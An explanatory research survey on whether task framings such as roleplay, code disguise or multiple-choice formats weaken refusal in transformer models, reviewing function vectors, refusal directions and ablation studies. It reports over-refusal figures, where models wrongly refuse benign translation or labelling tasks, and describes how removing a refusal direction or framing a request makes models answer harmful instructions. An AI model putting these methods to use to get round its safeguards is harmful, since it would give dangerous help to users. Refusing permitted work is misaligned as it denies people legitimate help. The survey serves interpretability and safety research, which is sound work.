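# Do in-context task representations bypass refusal in transformers?

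## What it would mean for a task to bypass refusal

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a passage of text continues. The companies that turn such models into chat assistants train them to follow instructions but to refuse some, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. The model has to infer from the prompt, the text it receives, both which task to perform (answering, translating, summarising, playing a part) and whether to refuse. A small body of research, much of it from 2026, examines whether the task can interfere with the refusal.

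A user can ask a chat model to answer the question "How does arsenic kill a person?", translate it into French, or label each word's part of speech. All three prompts contain the same sentence, but only the first calls for an account of poisoning. Models respond to this difference. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) put sensitive and ordinary text into twelve such tasks and counted how often Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, wrongly refused. It wrongly refused 18 of 49 translation prompts (36.7%) and 3 of 186 part-of-speech prompts (1.6%).

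So the task matters, but the figures don't show how. Nor are they evidence of a safety failure, because labelling the words of an unpleasant question is harmless. The worrying case is one where the model refuses a request on its own but provides the harmful content when the same request is part of a task.

### The hypothesis

A framing is the persona, scenario, task or format instructions that a user adds around a request without changing the request itself. The hypothesis is that the framing creates a task representation, an internal state that the model forms from the prompt and that determines which operation it applies to its input. The hypothesis also holds that this state, rather than any other effect of the added words, causes the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and that the request does not trigger refusal even though the model has recognized it as harmful.

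Research outside AI safety provides good evidence that task representations exist. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted vectors from prompts with worked examples and used them to make a model perform the same task in unrelated prompts. A model can also represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that when a model accepted a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the request still fell among those for harmful requests.

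The causal claim is harder to establish because adding a framing also lengthens the prompt, changes its tone, and may disguise what the user wants. Any of these could weaken refusal without a task representation contributing much.

### Inside a transformer

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one Llama model needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out in an introduction for non-experts. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to what is already there. The running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. If h(ℓ) stands for that vector after layer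 ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a₁(ℓ) + a₂(ℓ) + … + m(ℓ)

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the outputs of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. The MLP works on one position at a time and transforms what it finds there. Since everything goes in by addition, a later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote.

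Each token position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so words that come after the request cannot change the model's state at the request. If the whole framing comes afterwards, the architecture guarantees that the harm signal at the request will be intact. Measuring the signal there is informative only when at least some of the framing comes before the request.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. It then adds that token to the text and runs again. In a chat model, the last tokens before the answer are fixed markers from the chat template, the formatting that separates the turns of a conversation. One marker closes the user's turn and another opens the assistant's. Anything that influences the first word of the answer has to reach these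 start-of-answer tokens, which is why researchers look for refusal there.

### Reading and changing the internal state

Many properties of a text show up in the residual stream as directions. To find one, a researcher runs two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the activations (the vectors at a chosen layer and position) within each set, and subtracts:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

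In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took this difference at the template tokens to obtain the refusal direction. Adding this direction raises refusal, and removing it lowers refusal. Taking the same difference at the last token of the request gives a separate harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents the request as harmful.

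Two numbers describe how far an activation x lies along a direction r. Here, r̂ is r divided by its length, and ‖x‖ is the length of x.

projection = x · r̂

cosine similarity = (x · r) / (‖x‖ ‖r‖)

The projection measures how far x extends along the direction. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of x, so it depends only on the angle and runs from −1 to 1. In thousands of dimensions, cosines tend to be small. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine with the refusal direction of about 0.34 for harmful reference prompts and 0.03 for benign ones at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B. The two measures can disagree. If a framing makes the vector longer by adding other content, the cosine falls while the projection stays the same.

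A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used one of the plainest kinds, logistic regression:

P(refusal given x) = σ(w · x + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may even be detecting something other than what it was trained to find. Maskey and colleagues trained a probe to tell mistaken refusals from proper ones and got very high accuracy from the first layer, before the model had computed much. They suspect that the probe had learnt differences in wording between the datasets.

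A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. People then name the features by reading texts that activate them, and the names can be wrong. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a feature, found with a related method, that had seemed specific to making bombs but also responded to usernames containing "bomb".

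To learn what a model uses, one has to intervene. Steering adds a multiple α of a direction and lets the rest of the computation run on:

x ← x + αr

Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

x ← x − (x · r̂) r̂

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the matching activation from another run. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. If copying one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run makes the model answer Paris, that activation was enough to change the answer.

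Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions of patching test different things. If copying an activation from a refused prompt into an answered one makes the model refuse, that activation is sufficient for refusal in that setting. If copying in the other direction removes the refusal, the original activation was necessary. An activation can pass one test and fail the other. For example, when either of two components can produce the refusal, knocking out one changes little. Some models also have backup heads that compensate for a knocked-out component, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which they made up for about 70% of the loss.

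### Four explanations for a lost refusal

If a model refuses a bare request but answers the framed version, several things could have gone wrong between the request and the answer.

The framing may have stopped the model from recognising the request as harmful, which we call unregistered harm. In that case, the refusal mechanism can work normally and still have nothing to respond to. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern for requests disguised as computer code. Just before the answer, the activations looked much like those for harmless prompts. Signs of recognition returned while the model was writing, after it had begun to comply. A claim that a model "did not notice" harm therefore has to specify when.

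Under weakened transfer, the model represents the harm at the request tokens, but hardly any of that signal reaches the start-of-answer tokens. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) report this pattern for roleplay in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They call it a pattern because they did not identify the mechanism that carries the signal between the two positions.

A task may also bypass refusal through competition, where a refusal signal forms but the task's answer outweighs it when the model scores its next token. Multiple-choice questions are the natural place to look for this, because they push the model strongly towards answering with a single letter.

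In late blocking, the model computes a refusal, but something in the later layers stops it from reaching the output. Yin and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In the poorly aligned ones, the probe's refusal score stayed high through the reasoning and dropped at the last few tokens before the answer. A small set of attention heads accounted for much of the drop. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar pattern in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that refuses less reliably outside English. Attention in its last layer works against refusal, and halving that layer's attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had been answering.

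Four measurements can help tell these explanations apart. In the table, "early" and "late" refer to layers, and the restored direction is the refusal direction at the start of the answer.

| Explanation | Is harm decodable at the request? | Refusal direction where the answer begins | Restoring that direction | Removing the task representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered harm | No, or far less clearly | Usually weak | Refusal returns, early or late | Refusal returns only if the representation was hiding the harm |
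| Weakened transfer | Yes | Weak | Refusal returns, early or late | Refusal returns if the representation was holding back the transfer |
| Competition | Yes | Close to its level for the bare request, beside a strong signal for the task's answer | Little change at normal strength, since the signal is already there; extra strength may tip the balance | Refusal returns with nothing added |
| Late blocking | Yes | Strong in the middle layers, then reduced or without effect | Early: little change. Late, past the block: refusal returns | Refusal returns only if the representation drives the block |

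Restoring the refusal direction is the easiest of these tests to misread. Arditi and colleagues could make models refuse harmless requests by adding this direction, so if refusal returns after a large amount is added, that is only weak evidence about what the framing did. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that some of their edits made models refuse harmless requests more often. A fair test adds back about as much of the direction as the framing removed and applies the same edit to matched harmless prompts.

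The contrast between early and late also depends on which direction one adds. Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction to one layer at a time of their 19-layer model, at every step of generation. Refusal returned in 93% of cases at layer 8 and in 29% at layer 14. This appears to be the reverse of what the table predicts for late blocking, but the model still has to turn a harm signal into a refusal, and by layer 14 it has few layers left to do so. The success at layer 8 also suggests that adding the direction strongly enough can overcome a block.

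Only the last column tests whether the task causes the failure. The other measurements show where the failure occurs, but they could come out the same if the length or tone of the framing had caused it. A null result in the last column is weak evidence against a role for the task, because backup components can compensate. A positive result requires a check that the model is refusing and hasn't just lost the ability to respond sensibly to the prompt.

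The explanation may differ between framings. Chua and colleagues found that a persona framing suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact, while a method that rewrites the request did the opposite.

### Which of these is a bypass

Strictly, only weakened transfer fits the hypothesis, and only where the task representation causes it. In weakened transfer, the model detects the harm but refusal does not activate. In competition and late blocking, refusal activates but is then overridden. A task representation could cause that too, but "override" describes it better than "bypass". Unregistered harm is not a bypass, because the model never detects anything to refuse. The multiple-choice work falls between bypass and override. Epifantsev and colleagues describe choosing a letter as competing with refusal, but in their measurements the refusal signal barely builds up.

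The user sees the same harmful answer in every case, but the remedies differ. A monitor like the one Zhao and colleagues propose, which reads the model's own harm signal as the model processes the request, is of little or no use unless the model registers harm.

A bypass must also be distinguished from a correct decision to comply. Maskey and colleagues count refusing a benign task as a mistake, however harmful the text inside it. They separate closed-ended tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, which return a bounded result, from open-ended ones, such as continuing a passage, where the output can restate or extend the harmful material and a refusal is defensible. They list translation as benign, which is debatable because dangerous instructions are still dangerous when translated. A workable test is whether the answer, taken out of its framing, would help someone achieve the aim of the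 bare request, which a list of nouns and verbs would not.

Measurements of the model's internal state cannot show whether a task has bypassed refusal. When a model correctly labels the words of a violent sentence, its internal state may well show detectable harm at the sentence and a weak refusal signal where the answer begins. Weakened transfer between the two would produce the same pattern. The two cases differ in what the model then writes, so researchers testing for bypass have to judge the answers as well as count the refusals.

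Researchers also need to judge whether a refusal was warranted, because a framing that removes a mistaken refusal corrects an error. For example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a plain question about how to detect a bomb but refused when the word "bomb" was spelled out letter by letter.

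## How examples and instructions create a task representation

The idea that a model holds its current task as an internal state comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow" without an instruction to name colours. The model must have inferred the task from the pairs and carried some representation of it to the last arrow. In 2023, two research groups copied that representation from one prompt into another.

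### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model works in two stages:

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

Here T is the whole model, S is the set of examples and x is the new query. The early layers (A) compress the examples into one vector θ, and the later layers (f) apply that vector to the query without using the examples directly.

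An ordinary run cannot test this because every layer has access to both the examples and the query, so Hendel and colleagues split the run in two. They first gave the model the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after an intermediate layer. This saved state, called the task vector, could not contain the answer to the real query because the real query was not in the prompt. They then gave the model only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's residual stream at the same layer with the task vector.

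Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, the task vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples, compared with 10–20% for the query alone. On naming a country's capital, LLaMA 13B, an early open model from Meta, scored 17% with the query alone, 84% with the task vector and 86% with the examples. The vector worked poorly on some tasks. Pythia 2.8B, a smaller open model, translated English words into Spanish with 76% accuracy from examples but only 26% from the vector.

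In a second experiment, which is closer to the question of refusal, Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for a conflicting one. Given examples of picking the last item in a list, the model normally did so 95% of the time. After they inserted the vector for picking the first item, it picked the first item 78% of the time. So a state at a single token position can outweigh what the rest of the prompt demonstrates, which raises the question of whether it could also outweigh a signal to refuse.

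The experiment does not test whether task vectors bypass refusal, because the models had no refusal training and both competing tasks were harmless. The method also replaces everything at the chosen position. In a chat model, that would include any refusal signal already there, so inserting a task vector from a harmless prompt could remove a refusal even if the task information in the vector had no effect.

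*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that naturally formed task vectors are often weak and mixed with information from the query. In a framed prompt, the query is the harmful request, so a vector taken from that prompt may also carry information about harm. How task vectors form is still an open question. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples before it.

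### Function vectors, step by step

Todd and colleagues looked for a more specific task representation than the whole state. In a first test much like Hendel's, they averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to a prompt without examples. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They then examined the attention heads, because attention carries information about the task from the examples to the last token.

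Their procedure is easiest to follow with one task, naming a country's capital.

1. **Average each head's output.** The researchers write prompts with ten country–capital pairs followed by a new country, and keep those that the model answers correctly. For head j in layer ℓ, they average the output at the last token over all N prompts:

   ā(ℓ, j) = (1/N) Σᵢ a(ℓ, j)(pᵢ)

   Averaging washes out most of what is particular to France or Chile and keeps what the prompts have in common.

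2. **Spoil the examples.** They shuffle the answers, so that Japan might appear beside Santiago. The prompt still looks like a list of countries and cities, but the pairs no longer show how they are related.

3. **Restore one head at a time.** While the model processes a shuffled prompt, they replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and record how much the probability of the right answer y goes up:

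   effect(ℓ, j) = P(y | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

   They average this effect over prompts and over tasks, and rank the heads by it.

4. **Add up the best heads.** The function vector for the task is the sum of the average outputs of the top-ranked heads, a set A:

   v = Σ ā(ℓ, j), over the heads in A

   For GPT-J, A contains 10 of the model's 448 heads. The same heads serve every task, and only their average outputs differ.

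5. **Insert the vector.** They give the model a country with no examples and add v to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

With the vector added, the model named the right capital 83.2% of the time. This figure counts only countries whose capitals the model could name when it had ten examples, so it measures how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J was asked to continue a sentence about what comes to mind when one thinks of the Netherlands, it wrote about tulips and windmills without the vector and about Amsterdam with it.

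The vectors for some other tasks worked less well than the one for capitals, reaching 48.2% for antonyms and only 19.7% for putting verbs into the past tense. Averaged over six tasks, the vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without examples, and from 39.1% to 90.8% on prompts with shuffled answers. Accuracy was higher on the shuffled prompts both with and without the vectors, probably because those prompts still show what kind of answer the task calls for.

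A function vector seems to be more than a list of likely answers. Read directly as scores over the vocabulary, the capitals vector does favour words such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test whether this accounts for the vectors' effect, Todd and colleagues built substitutes that favoured the same top 100 words. The substitute for capitals reached 58.1%, a good part of the original's effect, but the substitute for antonyms reached only 4.8%. The real vectors also lost most of their effect when the researchers added them in late layers, which suggests that later layers need to process the vector after it is added.

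A task's vector that only raised the scores of certain answers could compete with a refusal when the model picks its first word, while one that sets off further computation could also change whether a refusal signal forms at all. Todd and colleagues tested neither possibility, since their tasks gave the models nothing to refuse.

Real framings often combine several operations, such as playing a character who translates a text. Function vectors can sometimes be combined by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues built a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list" from three others:

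last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

A vector built by arithmetic from the vectors for a task's parts scored 60%, against 32% for ten examples of the combined task and 15% for a vector extracted from such examples. The same arithmetic scored 7% for antonyms and 6% for French translation. Knowing the vectors for the parts of a framing therefore does not guarantee knowing the vector for the whole.

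### Inferring a task or copying a pattern

A model can sometimes continue a pattern without representing a task. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to the token that followed it, and raise the probability of that token coming next. If "Dursley" followed "Mr" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr". Many researchers had regarded these heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning.

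Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. To score a head for induction, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how strongly the head attended from each repeated token to the token that had followed its first occurrence. To score it as a function-vector head, they used Todd's restoration test. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still related, since a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of the heads in its model.

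Because of that relation, removing induction heads can be misleading: it lowers accuracy on tasks with examples, but some of the removed heads also carry function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. Earlier work showed that inserting a function vector is sufficient to trigger a task, and these removals show that the model needs the function-vector heads when it works from examples.

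Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on another measure that researchers have also called in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The two kinds of head seem to have a common origin. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none had later become induction heads.

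A prompt full of compliant answers might bypass refusal through a task representation, or through attention heads that copy the way earlier answers began. Only a bypass that used a task representation would support the hypothesis.

### Recognising the options and choosing among them

When a model represents a task, the representation has parts. Suppose the examples label film reviews "positive" or "negative". The model has to recognise that these two words are the possible answers and learn which one fits a given review. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads responsible for the first ability, task recognition, and the second, task learning.

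Their scores rely on the last step of a transformer, which compares the final residual stream with an output vector u for every token in the vocabulary. The output vectors of the possible answers span a small subspace. If a is a head's output and P projects onto that subspace, then

recognition score = ‖P a‖

learning score = average over wrong answers w of a · (u_correct − u_w), divided by ‖P a‖

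Heads with high recognition scores push the state towards the possible answers in general, while those with high learning scores push it towards the right answer and away from the others.

In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of responses that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, averaged over seven classification datasets. Removing the top 3% of learning heads reduced that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%, so the model still usually gave a valid label but more often gave the wrong one.

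This suggests how a task might outcompete refusal. If a request to choose an option engages recognition heads, they would favour the listed options over the opening words of a refusal, which is not among them, whatever the options contained. This remains a conjecture, since Yang and colleagues used harmless classification tasks and taught them through examples.

It would also cover only some framings. In an experiment on writing short film reviews with a given sentiment, a task with no fixed list of answers, vectors built from learning heads improved the output more than vectors built from recognition heads. Framing a request as a story may therefore depend on different heads from framing it as a multiple-choice question.

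Yang and colleagues also found that induction heads overlap heavily with recognition heads, and that removing induction heads badly damages recognition. This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt, who found that induction heads contributed little when they left the function-vector heads intact. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference. A head that copies labels is useful in classification because the right label has usually appeared in the prompt already, but when the task is to name the capital of a new country, the answer has not appeared. Shared heads may also explain part of the difference.

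*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that, in classification tasks, early layers separate the hidden states of queries that call for different answers. Later layers then align that difference with the output vectors of the labels. Adding examples to the prompt changed the first stage little and the second a great deal. If framings behave in the same way, a model would separate harmful from harmless requests early on under any task, and the task would affect what later layers do with the difference. That is roughly what the hypothesis requires. But this is an analogy from classifying reviews and questions, and only experiments on harmful requests can show whether a harm signal behaves the same way.

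### Whether instructions produce the same representation

All of these results come from prompts with worked examples. In most framings, the user instead gives an instruction, such as to adopt a persona or translate a text, without first demonstrating the task. If instructions set up a different kind of state, evidence about function vectors from example-based prompts would only partly apply to framings.

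Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended Todd's method to answer this. They used about 50 of the same tasks, had a large model write instructions for each, such as "Map a country to its capital city", and kept the five that worked best. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so in step 2 they instead used text of about the same length and probability as the instruction that gave no information about the task: odd sequences of tokens drawn from the model, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. The rest of the procedure stayed the same, with 20 heads in each vector.

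In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. This surprised Davidson and colleagues, who had thought that instructions might be worded in too many ways for a few attention heads to capture the resulting representation.

However, the top attention heads for examples and instructions were mostly different. Of the top 20 for each, 7 were shared in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average in models of this size, so chance does not explain the overlap. Even the shared heads produced different outputs for the two forms of prompt, though the difference was smaller in later layers.

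Davidson and colleagues then added both vectors at once. This worked better than either vector alone in every main model except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where they seemed to have chosen a poor layer. The two vectors may carry complementary information, but in a control experiment, adding the same vector twice did about as well as adding both for some models and tests. Some of the benefit therefore comes from a stronger intervention, though the study does not establish how much.

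The researchers also built vectors from the heads that mattered for instructions, using those heads' average outputs on prompts with examples, and then did the reverse. Both kinds of mixed vectors did worse than the ordinary ones, but the drop was usually smaller for the first kind. The heads that matter for instructions thus seem to play a minor part when the model learns from examples, while the heads that matter most for examples are less useful for instructions. Individual instruction heads also had smaller effects, which suggests that the model spreads an instructed task over more of its components.

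Training also affects the two forms differently. Davidson and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-2, an open model, published at successive stages of training. Vectors from examples worked at every stage. Vectors from instructions were weaker in the base model and improved after supervised fine-tuning (training on model answers) and again after preference training (training on comparisons between answers). The final reinforcement learning stage changed little. Developers commonly teach refusal in these later stages too, so a model may learn to handle instructions and harmful requests over the same period. The study did not examine whether the two share any heads.

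Davidson and colleagues point out that their method's failure to find a common representation does not prove that none exists. The method may also account for part of the difference between the heads. Shuffled examples still show the format of the answer, while a random passage from Wikipedia does not, so the heads may need to do different things to restore the right answer in each case.

For work on framings, it is safest to assume that a vector extracted from examples is a poor substitute for the state that an instruction creates. A researcher studying what a roleplay instruction does would do better to extract the vector from roleplay instructions, but even then the method may not work. Davidson and colleagues tested short instructions for simple tasks, and they note that the task representation could be hard to find for role prompts and deliberately obscured tasks, among other cases.

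### Tasks that a single vector does not capture

The method fails on some tasks that the model can perform. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, studied two steps in understanding a sentence such as "I do not call customer service often". The first is finding the negating word, "not", and the second is finding its scope, the part of the sentence it negates. They extracted function vectors and task vectors from GPT-J and the more recent Qwen3-4B, and tested the vectors only on sentences that the models had handled correctly when given ten examples.

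The vectors reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B for finding the negating word, but only between 0% and 50% for finding the scope, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the required form of the answer. The models had solved these same sentences from examples, so they had the information, but neither method captured it in a single working vector. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may not grasp scope well from examples, or that answers of several words are harder to trigger. The second possibility would be a problem for research on refusal, because harmful answers are usually long.

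*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) compares function vectors with in-context vectors in Llama-2-Chat 7B. Researchers compute an in-context vector from the differences between activations on contrasting examples, without looking for particular attention heads, and add it at every layer. The refusal direction also comes from a difference between two sets of activations.

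Function vectors did better on precise tasks such as capitals and antonyms, while in-context vectors did better at making toxic sentences polite and continuing negative sentences in a positive tone. Function vectors pushed the model in the wrong direction on the positive-tone task. Brumley and colleagues found a likely reason in the head scores. Function vectors worked well where the top 20 heads had a large combined effect, and that effect was small for removing toxicity. Adding function vectors at two middle layers improved their results on these broader tasks, so they contained some of the relevant information. The effect of in-context vectors varied considerably with the choice of examples, and at high strength they made the text less fluent.

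Playing a character seems more like changing tone than like naming a capital. If so, a few attention heads may account for only a small part of a roleplay framing's effect, and a vector built from them would understate that effect.

Other kinds of steering vectors can also be unreliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) derived vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. All seven types produced vectors that worked on average but had the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Vectors from different prompt types often pointed in different directions. Steering worked better when the activation differences used to compute a vector pointed in similar directions, which researchers can check before using the vector.

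### The test on 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of task and function vectors. It covers up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, while the original studies used only a handful of models. Its 11 tasks should suit the method. They cover antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translating single words between English and four other languages.

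For each combination of a model and a task, they measured accuracy with five examples, then measured how much of that accuracy a vector could recover with no examples. They ran function vectors once with settings close to Todd's and once with a wide search that varied the number of heads from 2 to 1,024 and the vector's strength from half to 64 times its normal size. They always tried every layer and counted the best. The table gives the share of model–task combinations that passed each level.

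| Method | 50% of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after the search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors recovered nine-tenths of the accuracy in only a fifth of cases. The search raised this to about half, but these figures are generous because they take the best result from many attempts. In some models, the vectors did not work at any layer. Where they did work, the best layer varied widely between models and tasks.

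The number of heads needed also varied. For naming capitals in Mistral-7B v0.3, a function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the model's total, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation out of English generally needed more heads than translation into it. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumption behind function vectors, that a few heads carry the task, does not hold in general. They found no clear explanation in the models' architecture or training. Models trained further after the base stage did better with function vectors on average but worse with task vectors.

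These failures are evidence against the claim that each task has one compact vector in a predictable place. They do not show that the models lack task representations. A model that gives the right capital after five examples must have some internal state that sets the task, whether or not a researcher can capture it in one vector.

Removing the task representation can test whether it causes the model to bypass refusal, but only if a researcher can find most of the representation. If hundreds of heads carry the task, removing the top 20 may leave it largely in place, while removing them all may damage refusal as well. A researcher also can't assume that a vector found in one model has a counterpart in another, even for a task as simple as naming capitals. At a minimum, such a study needs to check, in the same model and with harmless requests, that adding the vector makes the model perform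 the task set by the framing and that removing it stops the model from doing so.

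## How a language model turns recognised harm into refusal

Researchers have found a vector for refusal more easily than for many ordinary tasks. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in every chat model they tested. Later researchers also found refusal easy to control from inside the model, but they identified more than one direction that controls it and distinguished refusal from the recognition of harm that comes before it.

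### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful instructions from public safety benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They computed the difference between the mean activations on the two sets at every layer and every template token after the request, then kept the difference that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

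They then tested whether this direction was necessary for refusal. When they removed it at every layer and token position, the models answered most of the harmful instructions they had been refusing. To test whether the direction was sufficient, they added it at one layer while the models processed harmless instructions, and the models refused those too.

These tests show that the direction controls refusal, but not what it represents. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful instructions in such datasets and almost none of the harmless ones, so the difference between the means could reflect the harmfulness of the request, the coming refusal, or a mixture of the two. If it is a mixture, a framing that hides the harm would look the same along the direction as one that suppresses the refusal.

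### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions without averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, to minimise a weighted sum of three errors:

L = λ₁ L(removal) + λ₂ L(addition) + λ₃ L(side effects)

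The first error is small if removing the vector makes the model answer harmful prompts. The second is small if adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless prompts. The third is small if removing the vector leaves the model's answers to harmless prompts unchanged.

The resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means directions, or better, and did less damage to the model's other behaviour. Removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing the new direction lowered it only to 51.4. The difference in means therefore seems to capture some things that have little to do with refusal.

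Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for sets of perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N that controlled refusal in any combination of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

Such combinations form a cone. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions, so infinitely many directions can control refusal in the same model.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because removing one may cause a later layer to write less along another. The researchers therefore ran a stricter search for directions that stay unaffected in every layer when one of the others is removed. They found several of these too, and concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. The evidence for this is indirect, because the search optimised vectors to control refusal and took its target answers and refusals from models already steered with the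 original direction. Some of the vectors it found may control refusal when researchers manipulate them but play little part when the model refuses on its own.

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 types of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen-7B-Chat. These included refusals to help with crime, to answer questions with missing information, and to play along with requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over missing information or abilities.

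Yet the directions had much the same effect when the researchers added them. They steered each model on 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal. At the reported strength, every one of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts that called for it and at least 93% of those that did not. Agreement at that level means little, because a strong enough push towards refusal makes a model refuse everything, but the researchers saw the same trade-off between warranted and unwarranted refusals at lower strengths. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had no effect in Qwen. The wording of the refusals did change with the direction. Gemma, for example, tended to stress that it was not human when steered with the direction from requests that treated it as a person.

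Removing the directions produced larger differences. In a pool of requests that Gemma had refused, removing a direction computed from any single type undid at most 14.1% of the refusals, while removing one computed from all 11 types together undid 81.1%. Joad and colleagues also write that removing their main safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% of refusals that this undid in Gemma's pool. The size of the effect evidently depends heavily on the prompts used.

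If a prompt's framing lowers the activation along one refusal direction, the model may still refuse through another. A researcher who tracks only one direction has to compare its activation with the model's output.

### Harmfulness at the request, refusal after it

Zhao and colleagues began by observing that models refuse harmful requests much less often when the chat template tokens that normally follow the request are missing. The model already has access to every word of the request at its last token, so it must be doing something at the template tokens besides reading the request.

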